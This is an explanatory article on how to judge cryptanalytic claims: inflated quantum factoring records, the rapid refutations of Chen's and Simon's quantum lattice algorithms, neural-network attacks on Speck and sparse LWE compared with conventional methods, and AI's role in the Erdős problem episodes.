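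The number of digits can be a poor guide to how hard a number is to factor. In *Analyzing the Performance of Variational Quantum Factoring on a Superconducting Quantum Processor* (2020), Karamlou, Simon and Katabarwa factored 3,127 with four qubits and 6,557 with five, but needed only three for 1,099,551,473,989. Its factors, 1,048,589 and 1,048,601, are only 12 apart, so anyone with a calculator that shows enough digits can find them by taking the square root and testing the whole numbers near it.

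In a more extreme case, some of the same Shanghai researchers claimed the "first successful factorization" of an RSA-2048 integer with a D-Wave machine. The paper's ten numbers have 2,048 bits, but the two prime factors of each are only 2 or 6 apart, and ordinary RSA software would never produce such a key. Peter Gutmann, who had questioned Schnorr's abstract in 2021, and Stephan Neuhaus responded with a parody, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025). They factored all ten numbers in about 16.5 seconds each, using an emulator of the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. They also matched the quantum factorisations of 15 and 21 by having a dog called Scribble bark three times, since 3 is a factor of both.

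They mention another preprint, about factoring 4,096-bit numbers, in which one of the two factors was always 3. A reader can detect this by adding up each number's digits.

The most extreme shortcut is to design the experiment using the factors it is supposed to find. In 2013, John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed in *Oversimplifying quantum factoring* that anyone who knows the factors can simplify Shor's algorithm until it needs only two qubits, however large the number is. Their examples included a 768-bit number. They wanted to show that the size of the number is meaningless if the experiment's designers know its factors, not to claim a record. They also objected to the usual term for this kind of simplification, "compilation". Willsch and colleagues write that experiments simplified in this way are equivalent to flipping a coin.

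### Rules for a fair test

Gutmann and Neuhaus end their parody with serious rules for anyone who claims a quantum factorisation:

- A third party generates two random primes of 64 or 128 bits each, far apart, and multiplies them.
- The third party gives the experimenters the product and discards the primes.
- The experimenters may not use an ordinary computer to turn the problem into a different one first.
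- They have to factor ten such numbers.

The first two rules would have ruled out nearly every demonstration above, and they are easy to follow. The third is harder to defend because it disqualifies any method that splits the work between a quantum computer and an ordinary computer, including a method that could break RSA-2048. Someone responsible for RSA keys cares whether the numbers can be factored, regardless of which machine does it.

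Following the rules also doesn't prove that the quantum computer did the factoring. The products have 128 or 256 bits, and Gutmann and Neuhaus acknowledge that even a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, can factor them. A team could factor them on an ordinary computer and credit the quantum processor, either dishonestly or by mistake. Willsch and colleagues, who simulated Shor's algorithm on ordinary hardware, note that for numbers as small as theirs (up to 29 bits in this test), enough ordinary processing afterwards can bring the success rate close to 100%, however large the errors in the quantum part.

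The other weakness is that a team can pass by factoring numbers of only one size. Ducas, and separately Khattar and Yosri, learned more by running the method on larger and larger numbers. Willsch and colleagues did this more thoroughly for three methods of factoring on D-Wave machines. They plotted the success rate against the number of unknown bits in the factors, alongside the rate for random guessing. All three methods did better than guessing, by a margin that grew with size, but their success rates still fell exponentially. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of success halves with every two unknown bits. A 22-bit number with 18 unknown bits would then take about 500 tries, and RSA-2048, with about 2,044 unknown bits, would take about 2^1022.

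A plot like this needs a wide range of sizes. In March 2026 a proposal known as the JVG algorithm caused brief alarm, and Aaronson dismissed it in a post titled *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*. A reader commented there that the paper fitted curves to results at tiny sizes, which the reader called common in bad factoring papers. The largest number in the paper's tests was 1,363, according to another reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *possible new result in quantum factorization*. Almost any curve fits at that scale. For example, n² and 2^n are equal at n = 2 and n = 4, and at n = 3 they are 9 and 8, but at n = 100 they are 10,000 and about 10^30.

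Shor's algorithm would do badly in this kind of test today. Experiments with it have factored numbers up to 21, or 35 by the count of Willsch and colleagues, although Gutmann and Neuhaus regard the attempt on 35 as a failure. Willsch and colleagues used it to factor a 39-bit number by simulating a quantum computer on 2,048 GPUs, and they have challenged builders of real machines to beat that. Governments are replacing RSA anyway because Shor proved how the number of steps grows with the size of the number. Neither Schnorr nor Yan and colleagues had such a proof, so their claims depended on tests with larger numbers.

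## Two lattice algorithms refuted within weeks: Chen in 2024 and Simon in 2026

When an algorithm needs a machine that nobody has built, the only evidence for it is a written proof. Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University, in April 2024, and Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, in August 2026, each published an algorithm meant to let a large quantum computer solve lattice problems quickly. Like Shor, each offered a proof of how the number of steps grows. Both proofs were wrong, and other experts showed this within nine days of publication.

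### What Chen claimed

On 10 April 2024, Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from slightly wrong equations. In a polynomial-time algorithm, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Regev's proof ties LWE to the worst cases of other lattice problems, so Chen's claim covered those too. One is estimating the shortest distance between any two points of the grid. In n dimensions, Chen's algorithm would get within a factor of about n^4.5, or a billion in 100 dimensions. The fast methods already known are far less accurate, with a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension.

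The claim applied to a system only if its clock (17 hours in Regev's toy example) was large enough compared with the errors. A bigger clock with the same errors makes the problem easier, because the errors blur less of the answer. For small errors, Chen's algorithm needed a clock of at least about n² hours. The middle version of Kyber (now ML-KEM) has n = 768, so n² is about 590,000, but its clock has only 3,329 hours. Chen therefore wrote in the paper that he had not broken it.

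Hours later, a user called D P (2024) asked on NIST's public mailing list whether the algorithm was valid and how much risk it posed. Danilo Gligoroski pointed out the next day that Dilithium, the signature scheme that became ML-DSA, has a clock of more than n² hours at every size. Yunlei Zhao replied that the exact condition uses the number of equations instead of n, and that this number is larger. By that condition, ignoring constants, the smallest version of Dilithium would need a clock of over 500 million hours to be vulnerable, but its clock has 8.4 million.

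Divesh Aggarwal said that all this was premature and that "the most important thing is to check for correctness". If the result was right, he expected follow-up work to break most lattice schemes anyway.

The cryptographer Nigel Smart also studied the consequences, in notes that he updated almost daily. He was particularly interested in fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and often uses very large clocks. On 15 April, Smart (2024) concluded in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that the claimed attack applied to one such scheme, BGV, but not to Kyber, Dilithium or TFHE, another homomorphic scheme. Two days later, after working through the conditions and corresponding with Chen, he concluded that it applied to none of the four. For the systems with small errors, the algorithm would have needed hundreds of millions of equations. A public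 key contains only a limited number, and an attacker who combines them to make more also makes the errors bigger.

Aggarwal's priorities were right for people who could check the proof. Smart said that he was no expert in quantum algorithms, so his time was probably better spent on the question he chose. But he changed his answer in two days, before anyone had found the fatal error, and a company that acted on his first answer would have relied on a misreading.

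### Two errors in eight days

About a week after the paper appeared, Aaronson (2024) called it "a serious effort by a serious researcher" in *That IACR preprint*. He had asked the world's experts on quantum algorithms for lattice problems, but none was ready to give a verdict. The algorithm had nine steps and used mathematical tools new to the field. Few people knew both lattices and quantum algorithms well, so Hans Heum set up a chat server to bring together experts in the two subjects. It gained 400 members in two days, ten times as many as he had expected.

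The first error found was in the choice of parameters. On 16 April, Shmueli's *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* showed that Chen's parameters required more numbers below a certain limit, no two of them sharing a factor, than can exist. Between 1 and 100, for example, one can pick at most 26 such numbers, because the range contains only 25 primes and the number 1 adds one more. Shmueli added that the objection applied only to that version of the paper and that other parameters might work. Chen relaxed the requirement, and Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* reported that he seemed to have dealt with the problem quickly.

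The second error, in Step 9, was fatal. Hongxun Wu and the quantum complexity theorist Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about it on 18 April. Step 9 was the last step and was supposed to produce an equation about the secret. According to Chen's annotation, as quoted on Hacker News, it relied on a quantum state repeating at a fixed interval, which the state does not do. The mistake also shows up in a toy case with the numbers 3 and 5, where the state should have been spread over 75 points but Chen's formula has only 15.

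Chen had tested part of the algorithm numerically. The paper contains pictures of the quantum states in a two-dimensional example, which was small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer, but the pictures stop at Step 8. Simulating Step 9 as well might have exposed the mistake before publication.

Chen announced the error the same day, thanked Wu and Vidick, and wrote that he did not know how to fix it. He stated in the abstract that the main claim no longer held, but left the rest of the paper up in case others could use its techniques. Nobody had proved that the approach could not be repaired. A later paper claimed to complete the algorithm, but Apon (2025) rebutted it in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*.

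### Simon's dihedral algorithm

Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm had helped lead Shor to the factoring algorithm, commented on Aaronson's post. He wrote that he had expected a result like Chen's for years, because the obstacles "never seemed at all fundamental to me". Two years later he published his own attempt, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). The draft is dated 31 July, and *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken* (fprox, 2026) gives 6 August as the day it became public.

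The dihedral coset problem (DCP) is to find a hidden number from a supply of quantum states. Each state combines two values that differ by the hidden number, but a measurement shows only one of them. "Dihedral" refers to the symmetries of a regular polygon, which are rotations and flips. Shor's algorithm exploits a structure like the rotations alone. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, says that adding flips seems to destroy the quantum computer's power to solve the problem.

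Regev showed in 2004 that a fast enough algorithm for the DCP would also solve important lattice problems. His own algorithm for the DCP needs a solver for another hard problem, and nobody has such a solver. Simon claimed an algorithm that doesn't need one.

As Peikert understood it, this would break more or less all lattice cryptography. In *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026), the consultant Marin Ivezic considered ML-KEM the most exposed of the standards. FrodoKEM, which the French security agency accepts as a cautious alternative, was even closer to the claimed result because it uses plain LWE, without the extra algebraic structure of ML-KEM.

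The draft itself gave reasons for caution:

- Simon had marked it "Preliminary Draft" and gave several of the proofs only as sketches.
- The step from the DCP to LWE relied partly on private communications with two colleagues.
- Ivezic noticed that it stated the size of the LWE errors as a number above 1, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.
- The algorithm needed at least n^13 quantum states, which is already 10^26 for n = 100, so even a correct proof would not have given a practical attack.

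The last of the four points is the weakest. Daniel J. Bernstein noted during the checking that the first polynomial-time method for proving numbers prime had an exponent of 12, which later work reduced to 6.

### From a flawed proof to an impossible algorithm

Most of the checking again took place on a chat server, and this time Simon took part. By 9 August, three days after publication, readers had found problems in two of the proof's lemmas (intermediate results).

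Lemma 3 was meant to show that quantities called amplitudes stay within bounds. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. If 10,000 terms of size 1 have independent random signs, their sum is usually around 100 in size. If they all have the same sign, it is 10,000. Simon had treated the signs as independent when they were not. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer who now works at the defence company Anduril, thought he could repair the proof but got stuck. On 10 August he called the lemma "clearly false".

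Lemma 4 had a similar problem. Simon had used a quantity that can never be negative in place of a sum whose terms can cancel. The proof therefore did not rule out that the algorithm returns the wrong answer every time, in which case running it again would not help.

Simon acknowledged in a note that his first draft had confused two probability distributions, and he posted a revised proof on 11 August. Apon answered that night with a one-page counterexample. The algorithm might still have worked for reasons nobody had proved. Peikert said in his interview, recorded on 13 August, that the status of the claim was "still kind of up in the air" and called a flawed proof an "insufficient conclusion".

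On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) settled the question in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. They left Simon's proof aside and showed that the algorithm itself cannot work and that no better analysis could make it work. Each quantum state comes with a random number, its label. Simon's algorithm makes almost no use of the last two-thirds of each label's digits, and without them it can guess the last binary digit of the secret hardly better than a coin flip. The paper's theorem also covers a much broader class of algorithms.

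Bernstein (2026) concluded that the running time of Simon's algorithm, divided by its probability of success, is therefore at least 2^(n/9). This is exponential in n, so for large n the algorithm is slower than one that Greg Kuperberg published in 2005.

Gupte and colleagues released a Lean version of their proof, so others could confirm it without following every step. Those readers still had to check that the formal statement described Simon's algorithm. In *Quantum algorithms for LWE*, Robson (2024) had asked other Lean users in April 2024 whether anyone was verifying parts of Chen's paper. They replied that it was too early and that Lean was not yet equipped to reason about quantum algorithms.

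AI had at most a small part in either case. Chen's case shows no sign of it, and his note on the error credits only Wu and Vidick. Simon's draft thanks five people and mentions no AI tool. Elena Kirshanova, a co-author of earlier work that Simon built on, reported that an AI-assisted analysis had "potentially found a bug in Lemma 4", the same lemma where human readers had found one. The analysis was a useful second opinion but did not settle the matter. Gupte and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether AI helped with the Lean code.

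Chen and Simon both relied on a property that their quantum states did not have, a repeating pattern in Chen's case and independent signs in Simon's. Such mistakes are hard for outsiders to spot because the surrounding calculations can all be correct.

### What surviving a week is worth

The table shows what a careful observer could have said at each stage, counting from the day each paper became public.

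| Time | Chen (10 April 2024) | Simon (6 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Serious claim, unchecked; by Chen's own account it does not break Kyber | Serious claim, unchecked; some proofs are only sketches, and there is no attack on any standard |
| Day 4 | No published error, but no expert endorsement | Gaps in the proof; one expert calls a lemma false; the algorithm might still work |
| Day 7 | One error found and apparently repaired | Gaps still open; the algorithm might still work |
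| Outcome | Day 8: the last step fails, and Chen knows no repair | Day 9: the algorithm cannot work, by a computer-checked proof |

Chen's paper was refuted on day 8. On day 4, it had looked sounder than Simon's. On day 7, someone could have argued that it had survived a week of attention from hundreds of people and that Chen had already answered one objection.

If nobody finds an error in a paper within a week, that is some evidence that the paper is right, but not much. Suppose that one in ten serious claims of this kind is right, and that half of the wrong ones go a week without being refuted. Out of 100 claims, 10 right ones and 45 wrong ones would still stand after a week, so a claim that still stood would have only an 18% chance of being right. These figures are invented, and there are too few real cases to produce better ones. An earlier quantum attack on a lattice problem, by Lior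 Eldar and Peter Shor in 2016, seemed plausible for only a day or so before Regev found the mistake, according to a comment under Aaronson's post. Chen's and Simon's papers were also wrong, but both went more than a week before being refuted.

The number of days matters less than whether someone able to find the error has read the step that contains it. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026) suggests that everyone qualified to review Simon's paper could probably fit in a room. Smart, Ivezic and the Cryptography Engineering blogger all wrote that they could not judge the central argument. Their articles were useful but did not increase the number of people who had checked the proof. Simon's acknowledgements were no better as evidence. He thanked Vidick, who had found Chen's error, and Seyoon Ragavan, who then helped to refute Simon's proof.

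It is just as risky to dismiss a paper at the first reported error. Shmueli's objection to Chen was correct, but it did not invalidate the algorithm. The gaps in Simon's lemmas left the question open for another six days. An observer therefore needs to check whether an error affects a parameter, the proof or the algorithm itself.

General suspicion of quantum algorithms doesn't help much either. Nobody can run Shor's algorithm on an RSA key, but its proof has held since 1994. Readers who followed Schneier's (2024) advice in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, to distrust claims about the speed of quantum algorithms until someone can run them, would have to distrust Shor's too.

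Security officers did not have to settle any of this in the first week. Ivezic advised them to keep replacing RSA and similar systems with ML-KEM, because a quantum computer able to run Simon's algorithm could also run Shor's, which breaks RSA. For the same reason, combining ML-KEM with an older system would not have protected against this attack. For protection, he recommended having tested alternatives ready that do not depend on lattices.

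The refutation showed that this way of solving lattice problems fails, but not that the problems are hard. Unlike Chen, Simon did not withdraw his claim. In mid-August he wrote that he was evaluating the refutation, and in October he added a note about it and posted another revision. Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result, which rules out any revised algorithm that still makes so little use of the labels. A version that made full use of the labels would need a new check.

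## Neural-network attacks on ciphers and lattice problems, 2019 to 2026

Unlike the algorithms that Chen and Simon claimed, which nobody could run, neural-network attacks on ciphers and lattice problems can be run and do recover keys, so critics rarely dispute that they work. Critics instead dispute whether older methods recover the same keys with less computing.

### Gohr's networks and the cipher Speck

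The US National Security Agency published Speck, a family of simple ciphers for small devices, in 2013. Speck32/64 encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds, using a 64-bit key. Aron Gohr of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, trained neural networks to attack versions with fewer rounds. He published the results at the CRYPTO conference in 2019 and presented them that November in the talk *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019).

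Each network received pairs of encrypted blocks. Half of the pairs came from messages that differed in one fixed way, and the other half were random. The network had to tell which was which. Cryptographers call a program that can do this a distinguisher. An attacker can build a key search around a distinguisher, although it doesn't produce the key itself.

Gohr chose a strong baseline, a full table of how likely each difference is to come out of the cipher. Computing that table takes about 300 processor-days, according to his code release, *deep speck*. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) gives the accuracy of both methods, on a test where random guessing would score 50%.

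| Rounds (of 22) | Difference table | Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

The network's lead in accuracy was never more than three percentage points, and at eight rounds the network was hardly better than guessing. Gohr still used this small advantage in an attack on 11 rounds, which he estimated would recover the key in 2^38 operations. The best earlier attack needed 2^46, or 256 times as many. Anyone can repeat Gohr's attack with the released script, which runs it 100 times on an ordinary PC. The script also contains a 12-round attack, which takes about 12 hours per run without a graphics processor and succeeds about 40% of the time.

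So Gohr's result was correct and new, and it beat a fair baseline, but it covered only half of the cipher's rounds. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, extended the approach to 13 rounds, using 2^48 operations and succeeding 21% of the time. The two extra rounds required about a thousand times as much computation, and the attack still left nine rounds uncovered. Bao, Guo and colleagues also viewed Gohr's result less favorably, describing the complexity of his attacks on 11 and 12 rounds as "comparable with" that of conventional attacks.

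It was unclear at first what information Gohr's networks used that the table did not contain. Gohr had shown that they used more than the differences within encrypted pairs, because they could tell the original pairs from altered ones that had the same differences but were otherwise scrambled. Benamira and colleagues traced the extra information to patterns one and two rounds before the end of the encryption. They then used these patterns to build a distinguisher for 5, 6 and 7 rounds without machine learning. It was about as accurate as Gohr's, ran faster, and needed no more data to set up.

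The network outperformed conventional methods at those sizes for about two years. Its lasting contribution was to show cryptographers that their standard tool did not use all the available information. Some cryptographers think Benamira and colleagues' explanation of the network is incomplete. Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024), for example, wrote that the specific features such networks exploit "remain unclear". But Benamira and colleagues are unlikely to have missed much, because a program without a network can match the accuracy.

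### The SALSA papers

In 2022, researchers at Meta and their collaborators began training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on learning with errors (LWE), a problem in which the secret is a list of numbers. The SALSA papers attack sparse secrets, in which nearly every number is zero. These secrets are easier to find because there are far fewer possible lists to search.

*SALSA* (2022) recovered sparse secrets of up to 128 numbers. Picante (Li, Sotakova et al., 2023) improved on it, and *SALSA VERDE* (2023) improved on it further. *Salsa Fresca* (Stevens et al., 2025) reached 1,024 numbers. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena et al., 2024) applied the method at the dimension and modulus of the smallest version of Kyber, now ML-KEM, but kept the secrets sparse.

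| Work | Dimension n | Nonzero values in the sparse secret | Clock size | Data and computing reported | Distance from standardised or recommended settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SALSA* | up to 128 | 1 | 9 bits | more equations than Picante needed | a quarter of the smallest ML-KEM dimension |
| Picante (Li and colleagues) | 350 | 1 | 32 bits | 4n equations, here 1,400 | clock about a million times ML-KEM's |
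| *SALSA VERDE* | 512 | 1 or −1 | 63 bits | 4n equations, here 2,048 | clock about 2^51 times ML-KEM's |
| *Salsa Fresca* (Stevens et al.) | 1,024 | 1 or −1 | 50 bits | data preparation 25 times faster than before | clock about 17 million times the recommended maximum for homomorphic encryption |
| Benchmark (Wenger and colleagues) | 512 | −2 to 2 | 12 bits | 2 million training examples; 28 hours on 3,216 processors, then 8 hours on 256 GPUs | only 9 nonzero entries, against about 350 in a real key |

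The dimension of the problems attacked grew eightfold between the first paper and *Salsa Fresca*. But the modulus also grew, which makes the problem easier, so a headline that mentions only the dimension overstates the improvement.

The benchmark did not use an enlarged modulus, so nearly all of the remaining difference from real Kyber is the sparsity of the secrets. Its abstract reports recovering secrets "for KYBER" parameters in 28 to 36 hours, which could be mistaken for an attack on Kyber itself. The successful attacks recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries. ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, draws each entry at random, and the chance that a real key of its smallest version has 11 or fewer nonzero entries is below one in 2^770.

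The neural network's 36-hour time is also its best case. The network solved one of the ten instances with 9 nonzero entries in the secret, none of the ten with 8, and six of the ten with 6. The data preparation simplifies some positions of the secret and leaves the rest untouched, and Wenger and colleagues noticed that the networks never succeeded with more than three nonzero entries among the untouched positions. At ML-KEM's dimension and modulus, 388 positions were untouched, and a real key would have well over 200 nonzero entries among them.

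### Conventional methods on the same problems

Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková (2023) made the first public comparison in *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art*, a short set of slides for an informal session at CRYPTO that August. They attacked test problems from *SALSA VERDE* with conventional methods, using scripts that came to fewer than 100 lines. One problem took 0.2 hours on a single processor core and another took 12 to 24 hours. They concluded that the neural attack was "several orders of magnitude behind the state of the art". Sotáková had previously co-written the Picante paper, which used the neural approach.

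They had run attacks on only two of the problems. For the others, the computation needed for the best conventional attack had been estimated, but nobody had released a program to carry it out. This affected the benchmark that Wenger and colleagues ran a year later, because they tested only attacks with open-source code. The conventional key-recovery method they tested recovered no keys in more than 1,100 hours. At ML-KEM's dimension and modulus, the neural network recovered keys with 9 nonzero entries. Cool & Cruel, a newer attack that prepares its data the same way but uses no machine learning, recovered keys with 11, and Wenger and colleagues named it the best attack on their benchmark.

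The failure of the conventional method was predictable. The standard software for estimating attack costs, which Wenger and colleagues also ran, gave it about 10^61 years even for a secret with 4 nonzero entries. Beating a method that had no chance of finishing says little about whether an attack is an advance. (They also tested another conventional attack, which was much cheaper, but it only detects whether the equations contain a secret and does not recover it.)

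*Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs* (Pulles and Vié, 2025) presents the missing program. Unlike the benchmark's conventional attack, the program takes advantage of sparsity, using a method from 2019. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026) includes the results in a broader comparison and calls the benchmark's treatment of conventional attacks severely flawed. The table gives core-hours followed by GPU-hours.

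| Dimension and clock | Nonzero entries | Conventional: solved | Conventional: average computing | Cool & Cruel: solved | Cool & Cruel: least computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 12 bits | 11 | 5 of 6 | up to 523; 6 | 2 of 10 | 4,508; 26 |
| 512, 12 bits | 12 | 4 of 5 | up to 2,773; 30 | no result | no result |
| 512, 28 bits | 25 | 5 of 5 | up to 164; 164 | 1 of 10 | 1,661; 10,752 |
| 1,024, 26 bits | 11 | 5 of 5 | up to 833; 9 | 1 of 10 | 1,856; 102 |
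| 1,024, 29 bits | 9 | 5 of 5 | up to 187; 9 | 10 of 10 | 1,833; 31 |
| 1,024, 29 bits | 10 | 5 of 5 | up to 845; 42 | 0 of 10 | no success |

The neural network performed worse than the conventional attack at ML-KEM's dimension and modulus. It used about 90,000 core-hours and 2,048 GPU-hours to find a secret with 9 nonzero entries. The conventional attack found secrets with 11 nonzero entries, a harder task, using less than 1% of the core-hours and less than 1% of the GPU-hours.

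The comparison has some weak points. Pulles and Vié generated new instances with the benchmark's settings and made only five or six attempts per row. They ran the 12-bit and 26-bit rows on an H100, a much newer GPU than the benchmark's V100s, so part of the saving in those rows comes from hardware. But the 28-bit row used older GPUs and still shows a 65-fold saving in GPU-hours. The zero in the last row makes Cool & Cruel look weaker than it was, since the benchmark reports that the attack solved one instance in ten with 12 nonzero entries at the same settings. However, the benchmark published only Cool & Cruel's fastest successes, while Pulles and Vié averaged theirs, which favors Cool & Cruel.

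Karenin and colleagues also ran a simpler conventional attack and Cool & Cruel on the same machine, at smaller sizes. With 128 numbers and a 50-bit modulus, the conventional attack solved ten instances out of ten and Cool & Cruel solved eight. With 192 numbers the results were mixed, and in one setting Cool & Cruel solved all ten while the conventional attack solved five. These results roughly support their description of the simpler attack as "competitive".

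They also showed that Cool & Cruel is a version of an attack published in 2017, and argued that SALSA's networks appear to carry out something similar implicitly. Unlike Gohr's network, which exploited patterns that cryptographers had missed, SALSA's networks seem to use a lot of computation to do what cryptographers already could.

*Salsa Fresca* describes its method as the only attack to have recovered secrets at its parameters. That may have been accurate when Stevens et al. wrote it, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than others if few people have tried. In the benchmark, at the same dimension and with a modulus of the same size, Cool & Cruel recovered secrets with 20 nonzero entries, while the neural network recovered none with more than 17.

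### The case for studying weak keys

The SALSA researchers did not claim to have broken any standard. Li and colleagues wrote that Picante "does not threaten" NIST's LWE standards. They studied sparse secrets because some people want to use them to make homomorphic encryption run faster. *SALSA VERDE* notes that developers of homomorphic encryption have considered standardising sparse secrets, and Wenger and colleagues cite a proposed scheme whose secrets have 64 nonzero entries out of 16,384.

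Karenin and colleagues, who criticize this work, agree that attacks on the benchmark's settings do not threaten existing systems, but that these settings are close to those of efficient homomorphic encryption schemes. Some of those schemes use secret keys with only 22 or 24 nonzero entries, though in much larger dimensions. Anyone choosing parameters for such a scheme should take these attacks seriously, especially the conventional ones.

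Wenger and colleagues give another reason, which is that designers mostly rely on estimates of the resources attacks need, and few people test those estimates. Their tests found discrepancies. For one attack, the standard estimator predicted 0.9 hours per run and the actual time was 65 hours, although the estimator also predicted far more runs than the attack needed. They hoped to measure progress towards ordinary keys by fixing the dimension and clock at realistic values and raising the number of nonzero entries. This is a better scale than dimension alone, and it made the later comparisons possible.

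They also found that the attacks recovered secrets with many more nonzero entries when they generated the equations with a poor random number generator, so a careless test could make an attack look much stronger than it is. Faults can also make test problems too hard. The organisers of the Darmstadt LWE Challenge, a public list of test problems, announced that a bug had made some of them unsolvable. A checker therefore has to ask how the claimant generated the test problems as well as how many the attack solved.

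### The position in 2025 and 2026

At ML-KEM's dimension and modulus, the conventional attack now holds the record, recovering secrets with 12 nonzero entries, compared with 11 for Cool & Cruel and 9 for the neural network. No SALSA paper reports recovering a secret of the kind ML-KEM generates. Wenger and colleagues thought further improvements might let the neural attack handle more nonzero entries, and nobody has ruled that out, but it would first have to match methods that run on a single server.

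Gohr's approach has attracted far more followers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, in their 2025 *Survey*, counted 238 citations of his paper by that February and reviewed 71 papers on distinguishers like his. Another survey, *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani), appeared in July 2026. The block sizes of the target ciphers have grown much less than the number of papers. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) studies two other ciphers with 32-bit blocks, and *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) reduces the computation Gohr's network needs on Speck32/64, the cipher he attacked. AES has 128-bit blocks, and the 2026 AI attacks on its reduced versions came from a language model, Claude, rather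 than a network trained on encrypted data.

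## The Erdős problems: old answers, easier statements and new proofs

Critics of the SALSA attacks asked whether older methods would have done as well. For a mathematical proof, the equivalent question is whether someone has already published the answer. A senior figure at OpenAI publicly got this wrong in October 2025.

The problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed them in more than a thousand papers and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website where each problem has its own page and status. By 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them "open", according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

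The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to look for existing papers. When he entered one of the Erdős problems, it returned a reference to a solution, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke accurately announced that the ten had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported, and Weil deleted the post.

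Weil had misread the word "open". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying that on the site it means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". One person's unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved, especially when few people have heard of the problem.

GPT-5 had still been useful as a search tool. In their own account, Sawhney and Sellke name the ten problems and list ten more for which they found partial progress in print (Weil's post had said eleven). They point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. The answers can be very hard to find, because an author who solves an Erdős problem by accident has no reason to mention Erdős. The answer to problem 1089, for example, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, and the answer to problem 707 follows from an example that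 Marshall Hall published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. A search for Erdős's name would miss both. Anyone with the right training can easily check a claim to have found such a paper by reading the paper.

### Problem 124 and the missing condition

Six weeks later an AI system produced a proof that was certainly its own, but there was a fault in the question it was given. In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with the start-up Harmonic, gave problem 124 to Aristotle, the company's system for writing proofs in Lean. Within hours Aristotle had a proof that Lean accepted. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

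The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, those of 4 are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and those of 7 are 1, 7, 49, 343 and so on. Can every sufficiently large whole number be made by adding entries from these three lists, using each entry at most once? Erdős asked whether this works for every set of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

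The version that Aristotle proved allows the 1s to be used. Sorted by size, the entries run 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and each is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. The entries before 27, for instance, add up to 42. By Brown's criterion, the sums that can be made from such a list have no gaps. In general, for any entry t, the powers of a base d that are smaller than t add up to at least (t − 1)/(d − 1), so over all the bases they add up to at least t − 1.

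The harder version excludes the 1s, and it may exclude the next few powers too. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list now starts 3, 4, 7, 9, so no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. A proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop, and Brown's criterion alone is no longer enough to show this. The bases must also have no common factor. If they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

Erdős posed the problem in three papers. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved it. Alexeev had worded his claim carefully, writing that he believed the formal statement to be faithful to "the conjecture stated on this page", and it was. The website had copied the easier wording from Erdős. Software that compares two formal statements would not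 have caught the omission, because the hypothesis was already missing from the English version.

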